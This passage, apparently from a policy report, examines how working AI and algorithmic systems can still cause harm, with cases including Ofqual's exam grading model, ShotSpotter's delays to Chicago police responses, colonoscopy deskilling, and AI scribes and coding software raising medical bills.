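Ofqual had consulted widely before the public reaction to the results, and 89% of respondents had agreed with the model's aims. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where officials tested whether people would accept the approach, they mostly asked about the process of calculating grades, not its effect on individuals. People can agree that grades should be consistent between schools and still object when they receive the wrong grade. The Office also found that officials had done little human review of individual results before results day, and called the concerns about large gaps between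 teachers' grades and final ones "predictable".

The committee's chair asked why Ofqual had not done a full dry run, in effect a silent trial, between 12 June, when schools' data were due, and 13 August, when A-level results came out. Ofqual did examine the data in those weeks, but it did not let outsiders see enough to check its work. Ashby and Witherspoon, the president and a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, wrote that they had offered two experts and that Ofqual would consider them only with a non-disclosure agreement that worried the society. Ofqual (2020) replied that on 3 July it had given the society assurances about the agreement, and that the society's account had caused widespread misunderstanding.

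These forecasts look very good in hindsight, but some caution is in order because people remember the warnings that came true. The society had also passed on a question from some of its members about whether predictions were biased against pupils from ethnic minorities, and Ofqual's analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

The government abandoned the model four days after the A-level results and let the teachers' grades stand. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said his inbox now held many more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had each used a similar model, and each withdrew it. Taylor took this as evidence that a better algorithm would not have saved the policy. The four withdrawals support him, but all four governments were grading pupils who had sat no exam, so the withdrawals don't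 show whether the public would accept a model that adjusted grades after a real test.

### A five-year limit on counting benefit

A choice in a specification can work against a group of people even when every prediction is accurate. The UK's liver score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years. Here are two invented patients:

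| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 37 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 11 |

The five-year score ranks the older patient first. Both patients would survive the full five years with a new liver, so their ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one. The score doesn't count the younger patient's extra decades. With these figures, the horizon would have to be longer than 14 years for her to rank first.

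One could defend ranking the older patient first while he is in more immediate danger and the younger one can wait. But if her condition worsens until she too has one year left without a transplant, her gain within five years rises to four years and the two patients tie, although a transplant would give her 39 more years and him 11. If the model also uses age itself to predict earlier death without a transplant, the older of two equally ill patients will score higher.

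A short horizon is defensible because doctors can predict survival over five years much better than over forty, and many people think urgency should count for more than years gained. We also can't tell from the arithmetic how many younger patients went without a liver. To learn that, the transplant authority would need to compare offers under the score with offers under the scheme it replaced.

### What collections of incidents add

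Inquiries like the one into the exam grades are rare. Most harm from AI is less thoroughly documented, and researchers have tried to learn from it by collecting many cases. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,200 incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review each submission. The supporting evidence is mostly news reports.

Mia Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted the ways in which these incidents come about into six mechanisms:

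| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system to do harm | An app makes fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful messages |
| Attack | Someone manipulates the system itself | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased output | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
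| Failure of human oversight | People fail to correct the system | Reviewers act on software that flags 97% of English tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in its setting | Scheduling software leaves Starbucks staff with unpredictable hours |

Integration harm fits the subject of this report most closely. Hoffmann defines it as harm from a system that works as intended, that nobody meant to be harmful, and that nobody is attacking or misusing. For example, Starbucks used software that predicted how busy each shop would be and assigned shifts to match. This saved the company money, but workers got their shifts at short notice and could not count on a steady income.

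Some harms from working systems are classified instead as failures of human oversight. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker describes the score as information, not a decision. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear for their licences follow the score closely. According to Hoffmann, patients with chronic pain have lost medication they needed. This could have happened even if the score were accurate. This report calls such cases displaced judgment, and the threat of prosecution was a major cause of it here.

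Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, so at most 111 (56%) involved no failure. Those 111 are a very mixed group that includes fake nude images and other deliberate abuse. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. Hoffmann's definition of failure also includes biased output, so the health risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably count as a failure, even though it predicted costs accurately.

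Perverse incentives are especially hard to classify. Hoffmann notes that distinguishing harm by design from integration harm depends on what developers and buyers intended, which outsiders seldom know. Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintended unless there is evidence otherwise. Court cases can produce such evidence, as in the disputes over insurers' predictions of how long patients will need care.

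In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) started with all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025 and used a language model to identify 286 that had happened at work. They could match 214 of these to tasks on which they had surveyed workers, and they attributed 179 of the 214 (84%) to a mismatch between the system's traits and the traits workers wanted.

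The traits come in twelve opposing pairs, such as imaginative and practical, or fast and explainable. For each incident, the language model read the news reports and judged whether the AI had shown the trait that workers did not want. It then judged whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. The most common mismatch by far was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one.

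The 84% includes systems that most people would simply call broken, such as a legal tool that invented court cases, which the study classes as too imaginative. The figure is therefore not the share of incidents in which a working system did not suit its users. Greater precision would prevent almost any error, so the method is bound to find many mismatches. Some of the cases do involve a system that did its job and caused harm. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers judged them largely on punctuality, and some lost their work over delays caused by traffic. The study gives no separate count of such cases.

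De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. This figure is based on a survey of 197 US developers, who said which traits they would want for each task. These developers had not built the systems in the incidents, so the survey is weak evidence about who was at fault.

### Missing denominators and missing cases

A hospital cannot use either study to estimate how likely a new system is to do harm, because that requires knowing how many systems are in use, including those that cause no trouble. Suppose that scheduling software and sepsis alarms are each involved in ten incidents. If 10,000 employers use the software and 100 hospitals use the alarms, the alarms are a hundred times as likely to produce an incident, but the database would show the same number of incidents for both.

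Which cases enter the database also depends on publicity. The exam grades became a national scandal because pupils across England got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. The hypothetical hospital alarm takes 19 hours of nursing time to answer, but no newspaper would report it. Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents integration harm for this reason. It probably also contains few systems that somebody stopped in time, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model after a pilot, although those cases would show which evaluations work.

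Slow harms may never appear in incident records. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found almost no incidents in which an AI system was too polite, but warned against taking comfort from this, because the harm from an overly agreeable system can take time to surface. Hoffmann makes a similar point about students who come to rely too much on AI. When a doctor slowly loses the ability to spot a tumour unaided, there is no single event to report.

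One well-documented case is enough to prove that a system can meet its specification and do harm, and an inquiry can establish who knew what and when. If MPs had not questioned Ofqual, the public might have known far less about what officials had studied in June, and the harm to strong pupils at weak schools could have seemed unexpected. Database entries built from a few news stories rarely include what the developer tested, so readers can seldom tell from them whether anyone foresaw the harm.

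## Before-and-after studies of workload, skill and discretion

Slow harms that are missing from incident databases can still show up in routine records. Police dispatchers log the time of every emergency call, and hospitals log what their doctors find. Researchers can compare these records from before and after an organization began using an AI system.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. If crime rises in the year that a police force buys new software, officers will take longer to reach callers whatever the software does. A *difference-in-differences* study measures the change in places that got a system and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not. The result is the system's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

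### What Chicago bought

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones, mounted on buildings and streetlights, that detects gunfire. Software classifies loud bangs and locates them by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then checks the recording, and the police typically get an alert within a minute of the bang. Chicago adopted the system to respond to gunfire faster and locate it more precisely.

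The evidence that ShotSpotter meets its specification is decent but incomplete. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025) collects tests in which the system identified 70% to 99% of test gunfire, depending on the city. New York's comptroller found that it generally met the limit in its contract there, which was to miss no more than 10% of known gunfire. SoundThinking also cites an accuracy above 97%, but that figure counts only errors that customers reported, so an alert that nobody could confirm or refute counts as correct. In Chicago, a newspaper's analysis found that the system had missed about 20% of outdoor gunshots within range, though some of the missed shots may have come from silenced or small-calibre guns, which it cannot reliably detect.

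Chicago's inspector general estimated in 2021 that about 9% of the alerts turned up evidence of a gun crime. The rest were not necessarily false, because a shooter can pick up the casings and leave before anyone arrives. The officers' workload is about the same either way, since they have to drive to the spot and search it whether the bang came from a gun or a firework.

### Seventy extra dispatches a day

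Between January 2017 and May 2018, Chicago switched ShotSpotter on in 12 of its 22 police districts, starting with those that had the most gun violence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used this staggered rollout to compare districts that had the system with districts that did not have it yet or never got it. They found that ShotSpotter slowed the police response to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

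A 2024 draft of Topper and Ferrazares' paper covers about 3.6 million calls from 2016 to 2022, all "Priority 1", which means an imminent threat of death, injury or major property damage. On average, dispatchers took 4.7 minutes to send someone and officers arrived 12.9 minutes after the call. ShotSpotter added about 64 seconds to the dispatch time and 104 seconds to the total response time. The journey therefore took about 40 seconds longer, which suggests that the officers who were free tended to be farther away.

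Once all 12 districts had the system, it led to roughly 70 dispatches a day. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes:

- With one officer per alert, 70 × 20 minutes is about 23 officer-hours a day.
- With the average crew of 3.35 officers, it is about 78 officer-hours. Topper and Ferrazares give a figure of roughly 75.

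Dispatchers gave alerts the same priority as the most urgent calls and sent the same officers to both. An alert about a bang that nobody had phoned in could therefore tie up officers needed for a reported assault in progress.

A critic could reply that 78 hours is very little, about half a percent of the hours that officers worked in the 12 districts. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) makes a similar objection. Chicago gets 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, and in 2024 it got only 2,000 to 3,000 ShotSpotter alerts without an accompanying 911 call, which seems too few to slow everything else down.

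### Why short-staffed days were worse

Part of the answer is that waiting time depends on how much spare capacity is left, and a small amount of extra work can use up much of it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one officer handles calls that arrive at random. If the officer is busy for a share *b* of the time, the average wait is *b* / (1 − *b*) times the average length of a call. The table shows how the wait changes when extra work raises *b* by one percentage point.

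| Share of time busy | Average wait, in jobs | Wait after one point more work | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 10.1 | 12% |
| 95% | 19.0 | 24.0 | 26% |

A real police district has many officers and answers the most urgent calls first, so these percentages are only illustrative. But the pattern in Chicago was similar. Topper and Ferrazares split the days in each district by how many hours officers had worked. On the better-staffed days, ShotSpotter lengthened the wait for a dispatch by 14% and for an arrival by 8%. On the worse-staffed days, the figures were 27% and 17%.

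The delay also varied by time of day. Most alerts came in the afternoon, evening and night. On the shift from 3pm to 11pm, officers arrived nearly three minutes later than they would have without the system, while on the shift from 7am to 3pm the delay was close to zero. Any cause unrelated to the alerts would have had to slow the police down at the same hours.

Topper and Ferrazares also compared days with more and fewer alerts, using only districts that already had ShotSpotter. Each extra alert was associated with a delay of 6 seconds in dispatch and 8 seconds in arrival. Districts with the system averaged six alerts a day, so these delays add up to 36 seconds and 48 seconds, only about half of the total delay they attributed to ShotSpotter.

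The other half might come from alerts that arrive in clusters, or from something else that changed around the same time. Chicago was also giving officers body cameras and opening district intelligence centres with software that predicts where crime will occur. In districts that got both a centre and ShotSpotter, the centre opened an average of 73 days before or after ShotSpotter started. The delays remained when Topper and Ferrazares adjusted for both programmes, and when they left out any single district. When they left out all ten districts that never got ShotSpotter, the estimates still pointed to delays but became much less precise. The evidence that alerts slowed responses to other calls is strong, but the size of the delay is less certain.

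Officers had not logged an arrival time for about 45% of the calls, but dispatch times were complete, so the 22% figure is the more reliable one. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that the share of calls with a recorded arrival rose slowly, from 49.0% in 2022 to 59.6% in 2025.

In four districts, the first alerts came months after the official activation date, so Topper and Ferrazares used the date of the first alerts as the start instead. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) recommends interviewing people on the ground because a policy's legal start and its practical start can differ.

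### What the early tests could not show

Chicago had tried gunshot detection several times before the rollout. It tested the technology between 2003 and 2007 and rejected it as too expensive and ineffective, according to CBS News' *Chicago Police Testing New Gunshot-Detection Technology*. It tried again in 2012, in two areas of 1.5 square miles each, according to ICJIA's *Police Technology*. Some further testing followed in 2016. The full system later covered more than 100 square miles.

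A test on that scale could show whether the microphones worked, but it had almost no chance of revealing a delay to other calls. At the later citywide rate, three square miles would produce about two alerts a day, or one a day in each of two districts. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that one alert a day delays the average arrival by 8 seconds.

An 8-second delay would have been hard to notice. A typical district had about 64 Priority 1 calls a day, and a little over half had a recorded arrival time. Arrival times had a standard deviation of 13 minutes, so chance alone would typically shift a district's yearly average by about 10 seconds from one year to the next. The test areas were violent, so they probably had more alerts, but even twice the delay would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

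A short test would also have missed the delays, which took several months to become clear in the districts that got ShotSpotter, while the number of alerts kept growing.

The 2012 test could still have informed a forecast. Someone could have counted the alerts, timed the officers, scaled the total up to the area of the planned rollout and checked which shifts had that many hours to spare. But when Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) evaluated the system in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, they found that Chicago had not kept the alert data from this phase because it considered it a pilot.

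Durham, North Carolina, kept better records. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* covers a 12-month pilot in three square miles, in which ShotSpotter more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications. According to VerBruggen, officers found no evidence of a gun crime in 91% of the alerts that came without a 911 call. Durham could use these figures to judge fairly well how much work a citywide system would add, but not how it would affect other callers. The city later stopped using ShotSpotter.

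In Chicago, the harm to other callers was found late. The rollout ended in May 2018, and Topper and Ferrazares were presenting their work at conferences by 2023.

### Faster to gunfire, slower to everything else

SoundThinking and its supporters point to studies in which ShotSpotter sped up police responses. Most of them measure the response to gunfire, so they do not contradict the finding that other callers waited longer. An alert can bring a patrol car to a shooting sooner while delaying its arrival at a burglary.

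Piza and colleagues tracked patrol cars by GPS in two cities. In Kansas City, officers took an average of 267 seconds to reach the scene of shots fired after an alert and 391 seconds after a phone call. In Chicago the averages were 139 and 149 seconds, but timing started only when the car came within 500 metres of the scene, so these figures exclude any time saved earlier. WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) cites police department figures showing that Chicago officers responded more than two minutes faster to an alert alone than to an alert accompanied by a 911 call. In Durham's pilot area, the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes.

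A fast police response can help shooting victims who are bleeding, because Chicago trains its officers to apply tourniquets and some victims have nobody to call for them. Six researchers used records of more than 41,000 victims to compare shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that would amount to about 49 deaths a year, according to Hecke (2026), in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 87 years of data to settle the question by standard statistical methods.

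They argued that the city should not wait for certainty. ShotSpotter cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing a single death a year would cover the contract. This is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but $9 million is only the price of the contract. A full account would also include the officers' time and the harm the delays caused other 911 callers.

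Some of the harm may also be medical. Topper and Ferrazares found that police took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical help. Ambulance crews in Chicago have to wait for the police if a scene may be unsafe, so some patients probably waited longer for treatment. Nobody has counted these patients or established whether any of them died as a result.

The effect on arrests is easier to estimate, at least roughly. The 12 districts together had about 770 Priority 1 calls a day, and about 3% of such calls end in an arrest, or 23 arrests a day. A 9% reduction means about two fewer a day. About 2.2% of ShotSpotter dispatches led to an arrest, or 1.5 a day. On these figures, the police lost slightly more arrests than they gained, though an arrest for a shooting may matter more than one for a fight. Some of the arrests at alerts would have happened anyway, because a neighbour would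 have phoned. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change across whole districts in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims.

A department with enough officers might get ShotSpotter's benefits without the delays. The researchers estimated that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to eliminate the delay in arrivals. They did not conclude that the city should have rejected the system.

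Results from Detroit suggest the delays may not occur everywhere. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compares areas that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with areas that got it in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%, but police travel times did not change significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because travel time leaves out the wait before a dispatcher finds someone to send, which made up more than half of the delay in Chicago. Other Priority 1 calls also fell by 10.4% in Detroit, which would have freed some officers.

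An alert can also change how officers use their discretion once they arrive. A lawsuit against Chicago alleged that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby, without any other grounds for suspicion. The city settled for $90,000, but the settlement does not establish how often this happened. If the allegation is right, this is displaced judgment, and it could happen even when the alert is accurate, because a gunshot on a corner is little evidence of who fired it. VerBruggen cites work by Piza and others that found similar racial disparities in police enforcement after alerts and after 911 calls. That is some evidence that alerts did not make officers more biased, but it does not show whether residents faced more stops in total because officers came more often.

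### The argument over the shutdown

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's contract in September 2024. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times should have improved once the alerts stopped, with larger improvements in the districts that had received them.

In May 2026, *Chicago After Shotspotter*, by the sociologist Rob Vargas and the UChicago Justice Project, reported that police response times fell after the city shut ShotSpotter down. In beats that used to have the system, officers reached Priority 1 calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited the analysis as proof that the city was doing what works.

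In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, attacked the analysis. Clark has an interest in the matter, but the central objection is correct. The six months before the shutdown were spring and summer, and the six months after were autumn and winter, when Chicago has less crime and fewer urgent calls. City Journal, which is independent of the company, made the same point. Response times had also improved by about two minutes in beats that never had ShotSpotter.

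Clark wrote that an honest comparison with the same months of the previous year would have shown an effect near zero. The Justice Project's site includes a year-on-year comparison, for the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025, and the effect is smaller but not near zero:

| Comparison | Minutes faster, former ShotSpotter beats | Minutes faster, other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
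| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The difference of 1.26 minutes is not far from the 1.7 minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was introduced. The similarity does not confirm either result, because the year-on-year figure has a weakness that removing seasonal effects does not fix.

If falling crime made police 10% faster everywhere, response times would drop by two minutes in a beat where officers used to take 20 minutes, and by one minute in a beat where they took 10. The difference-in-differences would be one minute, even though ShotSpotter had nothing to do with it. Chicago installed the system where gun violence was worst, and murders fell by nearly half over four years in both the city and the country. A general improvement could therefore have produced much the same pattern as the end of the alerts.

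Monthly figures that Clark took from the project's own data add to the doubt. The gap between the two groups of beats had almost disappeared in July and August 2024, before the shutdown. The former ShotSpotter beats did not pull clearly ahead until December, even though ending the alerts should have freed officers at once.

Clark also made a weaker objection, that Vargas had left out calls about gunshots. Vargas told WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) that response times to gunfire were impossible to compare because the city's data did not always distinguish alerts from 911 calls. Leaving these calls out is also the right way to find out whether other callers had been waiting longer. But the analysis cannot show whether ShotSpotter was worth having, because it excludes the people most likely to benefit from the system.

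The shutdown analysis is weak evidence on its own because it includes no measure of uncertainty for its estimates and does not adjust for differences between beats. The rollout study is much stronger because the districts started at different times, the delays appeared only after the system was introduced, and they were worst on the shifts with the most alerts. Researchers could repeat that study in reverse for the shutdown, comparing districts by how many alerts they used to get.

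Chicago has continued to look for a replacement for ShotSpotter, and requires the new system to cover the whole city and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy, according to WTTW News. A product could meet all of these requirements and still send officers to more alerts than ShotSpotter did, because ShotSpotter covered only 12 districts. In November 2026, voters backed the return of gunshot detection in a referendum, and the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

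### Polish doctors without their AI

Researchers have also used before-and-after records to look for deskilling, but without a comparison group. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. It is specified to help doctors find more adenomas, and randomised trials had generally found that it did.

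Those trials did not test how doctors who are used to the software perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI regularly. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

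| Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% |

Among patients examined without AI, the share with a detected adenoma fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). If it reflects a loss of skill, then in about six of every 100 patients examined without AI, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

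Nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods or to examination with AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. That would have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. The third row of the table gives some reason to suspect this. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas less often than the same group had without it in the earlier period. Either the doctors lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else lowered the detection rate.

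The centres were also much busier in the later period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had not come to depend on software.

Similar doctors at centres without AI would have made a useful comparison. If their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, half of the six-point fall in Poland would have had nothing to do with AI. If their rate had stayed the same, deskilling would be a much more convincing explanation. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills concerned people who go without practice for long periods, while these doctors were still doing many of their colonoscopies unaided. They may have stopped searching as carefully because they were used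 to the software doing it, a change of habit that might reverse quickly.

If the deskilling is real, it affects how to read the earlier trials, which typically compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues pointed out that doctors already used to AI may have performed worse than normal without it, which would make the software look better than it is. The Polish figures show how much the choice of baseline could matter. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than unaided detection in the later period, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection before the software arrived.

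## Billing records and court documents: when institutions are paid for what the system produces

American clinics and hospitals earn money from medical records, because insurers pay according to what the records document, whereas Chicago's police department earned nothing from a gunshot alert. Software that writes fuller notes can therefore raise the cost of care without changing the care. Insurers save money with software that cuts payments or ends care sooner. Most of the evidence comes from billing data and lawsuits, and nearly everyone who produced it has a stake in the argument.

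### How an accurate note raises a bill

An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Its specification is to write an accurate note and save the doctor time. Doctors seem to benefit. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

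American insurers typically pay for a clinic visit according to a coded level, with level 5 for the most complex visits. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year, and an insurer pays $100 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4 visit.

1. The doctors bill 4,000 visits at level 4. Another 1,000 visits are just as complex, but the doctors are too busy to write everything down, so they bill those at level 3.
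2. The clinic buys a scribe, which records everything. The clinic now bills 5,000 visits at level 4 and earns $30,000 more. Every note is true, and patients get the same care as before.
3. The insurer sees 25% more level 4 bills. The bills don't show whether patients are sicker, notes are fuller or doctors are exaggerating. The insurer buys software that cuts 1,000 of the claims to level 3, and gets its $30,000 back.
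4. The clinic pays staff to appeal against the cuts, and the insurer pays staff to answer them.

The insurer now pays the clinic what it paid at the start, but both also pay for software and appeals. The scribe may still be worth its price for the time it saves. A neighbouring clinic without a scribe is worse off, because the insurer's software also cuts that clinic's level 4 claims, and its less detailed notes make those claims harder to defend.

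The third step has already happened. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. They expect clinics that adopt scribes late to miss the temporary gain and then be paid the lower rates that follow.

The incentive is different in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run publicly funded health plans, mostly for older Americans. The government pays these plans more for members with more recorded illnesses, so a fuller note can raise the insurer's income. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses some insurers of calling their members sick when collecting from the government but healthy when paying hospitals. The association has an interest in this dispute because it represents hospitals,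 but the payment rules do create the incentive it describes.

### What scribes did to revenue

The best study of scribes and revenue is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) studied their own employer. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using data from January 2023 to April 2025. They measured billing in *relative value units* (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price medical services.

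| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | No difference | |

The weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Most of it probably came from extra visits. Billing rose by 0.04 RVUs per visit, so each physician would need about 45 visits a week for that increase to explain the whole gain. Physicians in the sample averaged roughly ten, which would account for only 0.4 RVUs. This calculation is rough because the physicians who adopted scribes may have been busier than average. But extra visits mean extra care, so the UCSF figures are weak evidence that scribes inflate bills.

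The physicians chose when to use a scribe, and those planning to see more patients may have been keener to get one. Billing by the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The finding on denials may also be out of date, since the data end six months before Cigna began lowering codes. Holmgren and colleagues did not examine whether the additional billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or *upcoding* (billing for more complexity than the case justifies).

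Trilliant Health, a health care analytics company, studied six health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose in all six systems, by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and about 14 to 20 points for new ones. Trilliant does not disclose in its analysis whether it has hospital or insurer clients.

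These figures are weak evidence about the effect of scribes, because the study had no comparison group and most of the period came before scribes were common. New national rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a code, giving less weight to the patient's history and physical examination and more to the difficulty of the decisions or the total time. An earlier Trilliant analysis, which did not select for scribe use, found that the share of doctors' office visits billed under a single one of the high codes rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2023. That is close to the smallest rise for returning patients among the six systems.

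Trilliant thinks the increase probably reflects better documentation. It argues that fraud would require a conspiracy between vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. But these systems all face the same payment rules, so each could push its codes upwards without contacting the others. Campbell's law predicts that codes will drift this way across systems when payment depends on them.

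Some health systems report larger effects than UCSF. Dai and colleagues cite an 11% rise in physicians' RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the company that sells the scribe. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Neither figure shows whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

### Coding software in hospitals

Hospital coding software, unlike a scribe, searches a patient's record, including laboratory results, for diagnoses that the hospital can bill. Insurers mostly pay hospitals a set price for each stay, based on the patient's *diagnosis-related group*. The price is higher if the patient has complications or other illnesses, so one extra diagnosis can move a stay into a more expensive group.

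In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that more complex hospital billing had cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reported that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions, meaning illnesses other than the one that brought the patient to hospital. The member companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per person per year.

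The $942 million covers the whole rise in complex billing, whatever the cause, so it is not an estimate of AI's contribution. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, acknowledged that multiple factors were involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

A brief from the insurers' data company six months earlier shows how such an estimate works. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, compared what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had not changed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

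extra spending = number of stays × rise in the complex share × price difference

If the share of complex stays at a hospital with 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, and a complex stay costs $5,000 more than other stays, the extra spending is 1,000 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $250,000. The result is the same whether the hospital changed its coding or its patients got sicker.

Wennberg and colleagues therefore looked for diagnoses that had become more common without a matching rise in treatment. Their main example is anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with hospitals where it had not.

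| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growing hospitals, 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| With a blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast growth started at about half the rate of the others. If the others were coding correctly, an overdue correction could explain the rise from 4% to 8%, but not the further rise to 12%.

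One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share with this anaemia diagnosis rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases with the diagnosis met the clinical criteria for anaemia. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity patients had a valid diagnosis, so most of the increase was wrong, although some patients may have gone uncounted in 2022. This is the strongest evidence of inflated billing, but it comes from one extreme hospital system, and the insurer stood to save money and did not report how many charts it checked.

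Nobody has shown that AI caused the jump. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their data used coding software, and relied on the trend's timing and companies' press releases to link it to AI. Hospital upcoding also predates these tools. Trilliant cites an estimate that upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practices. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that AI was accelerating incentives that already existed.

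### Telling better records from inflated ones

Hospitals and vendors reply that the old records were incomplete. LaPointe (2026) reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling coding tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation. Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians commonly leave out long-standing conditions. Muoio (2026) reported in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the insurers' association, granted that there might be "an element of correct coding", though she thought upcoding was more likely.

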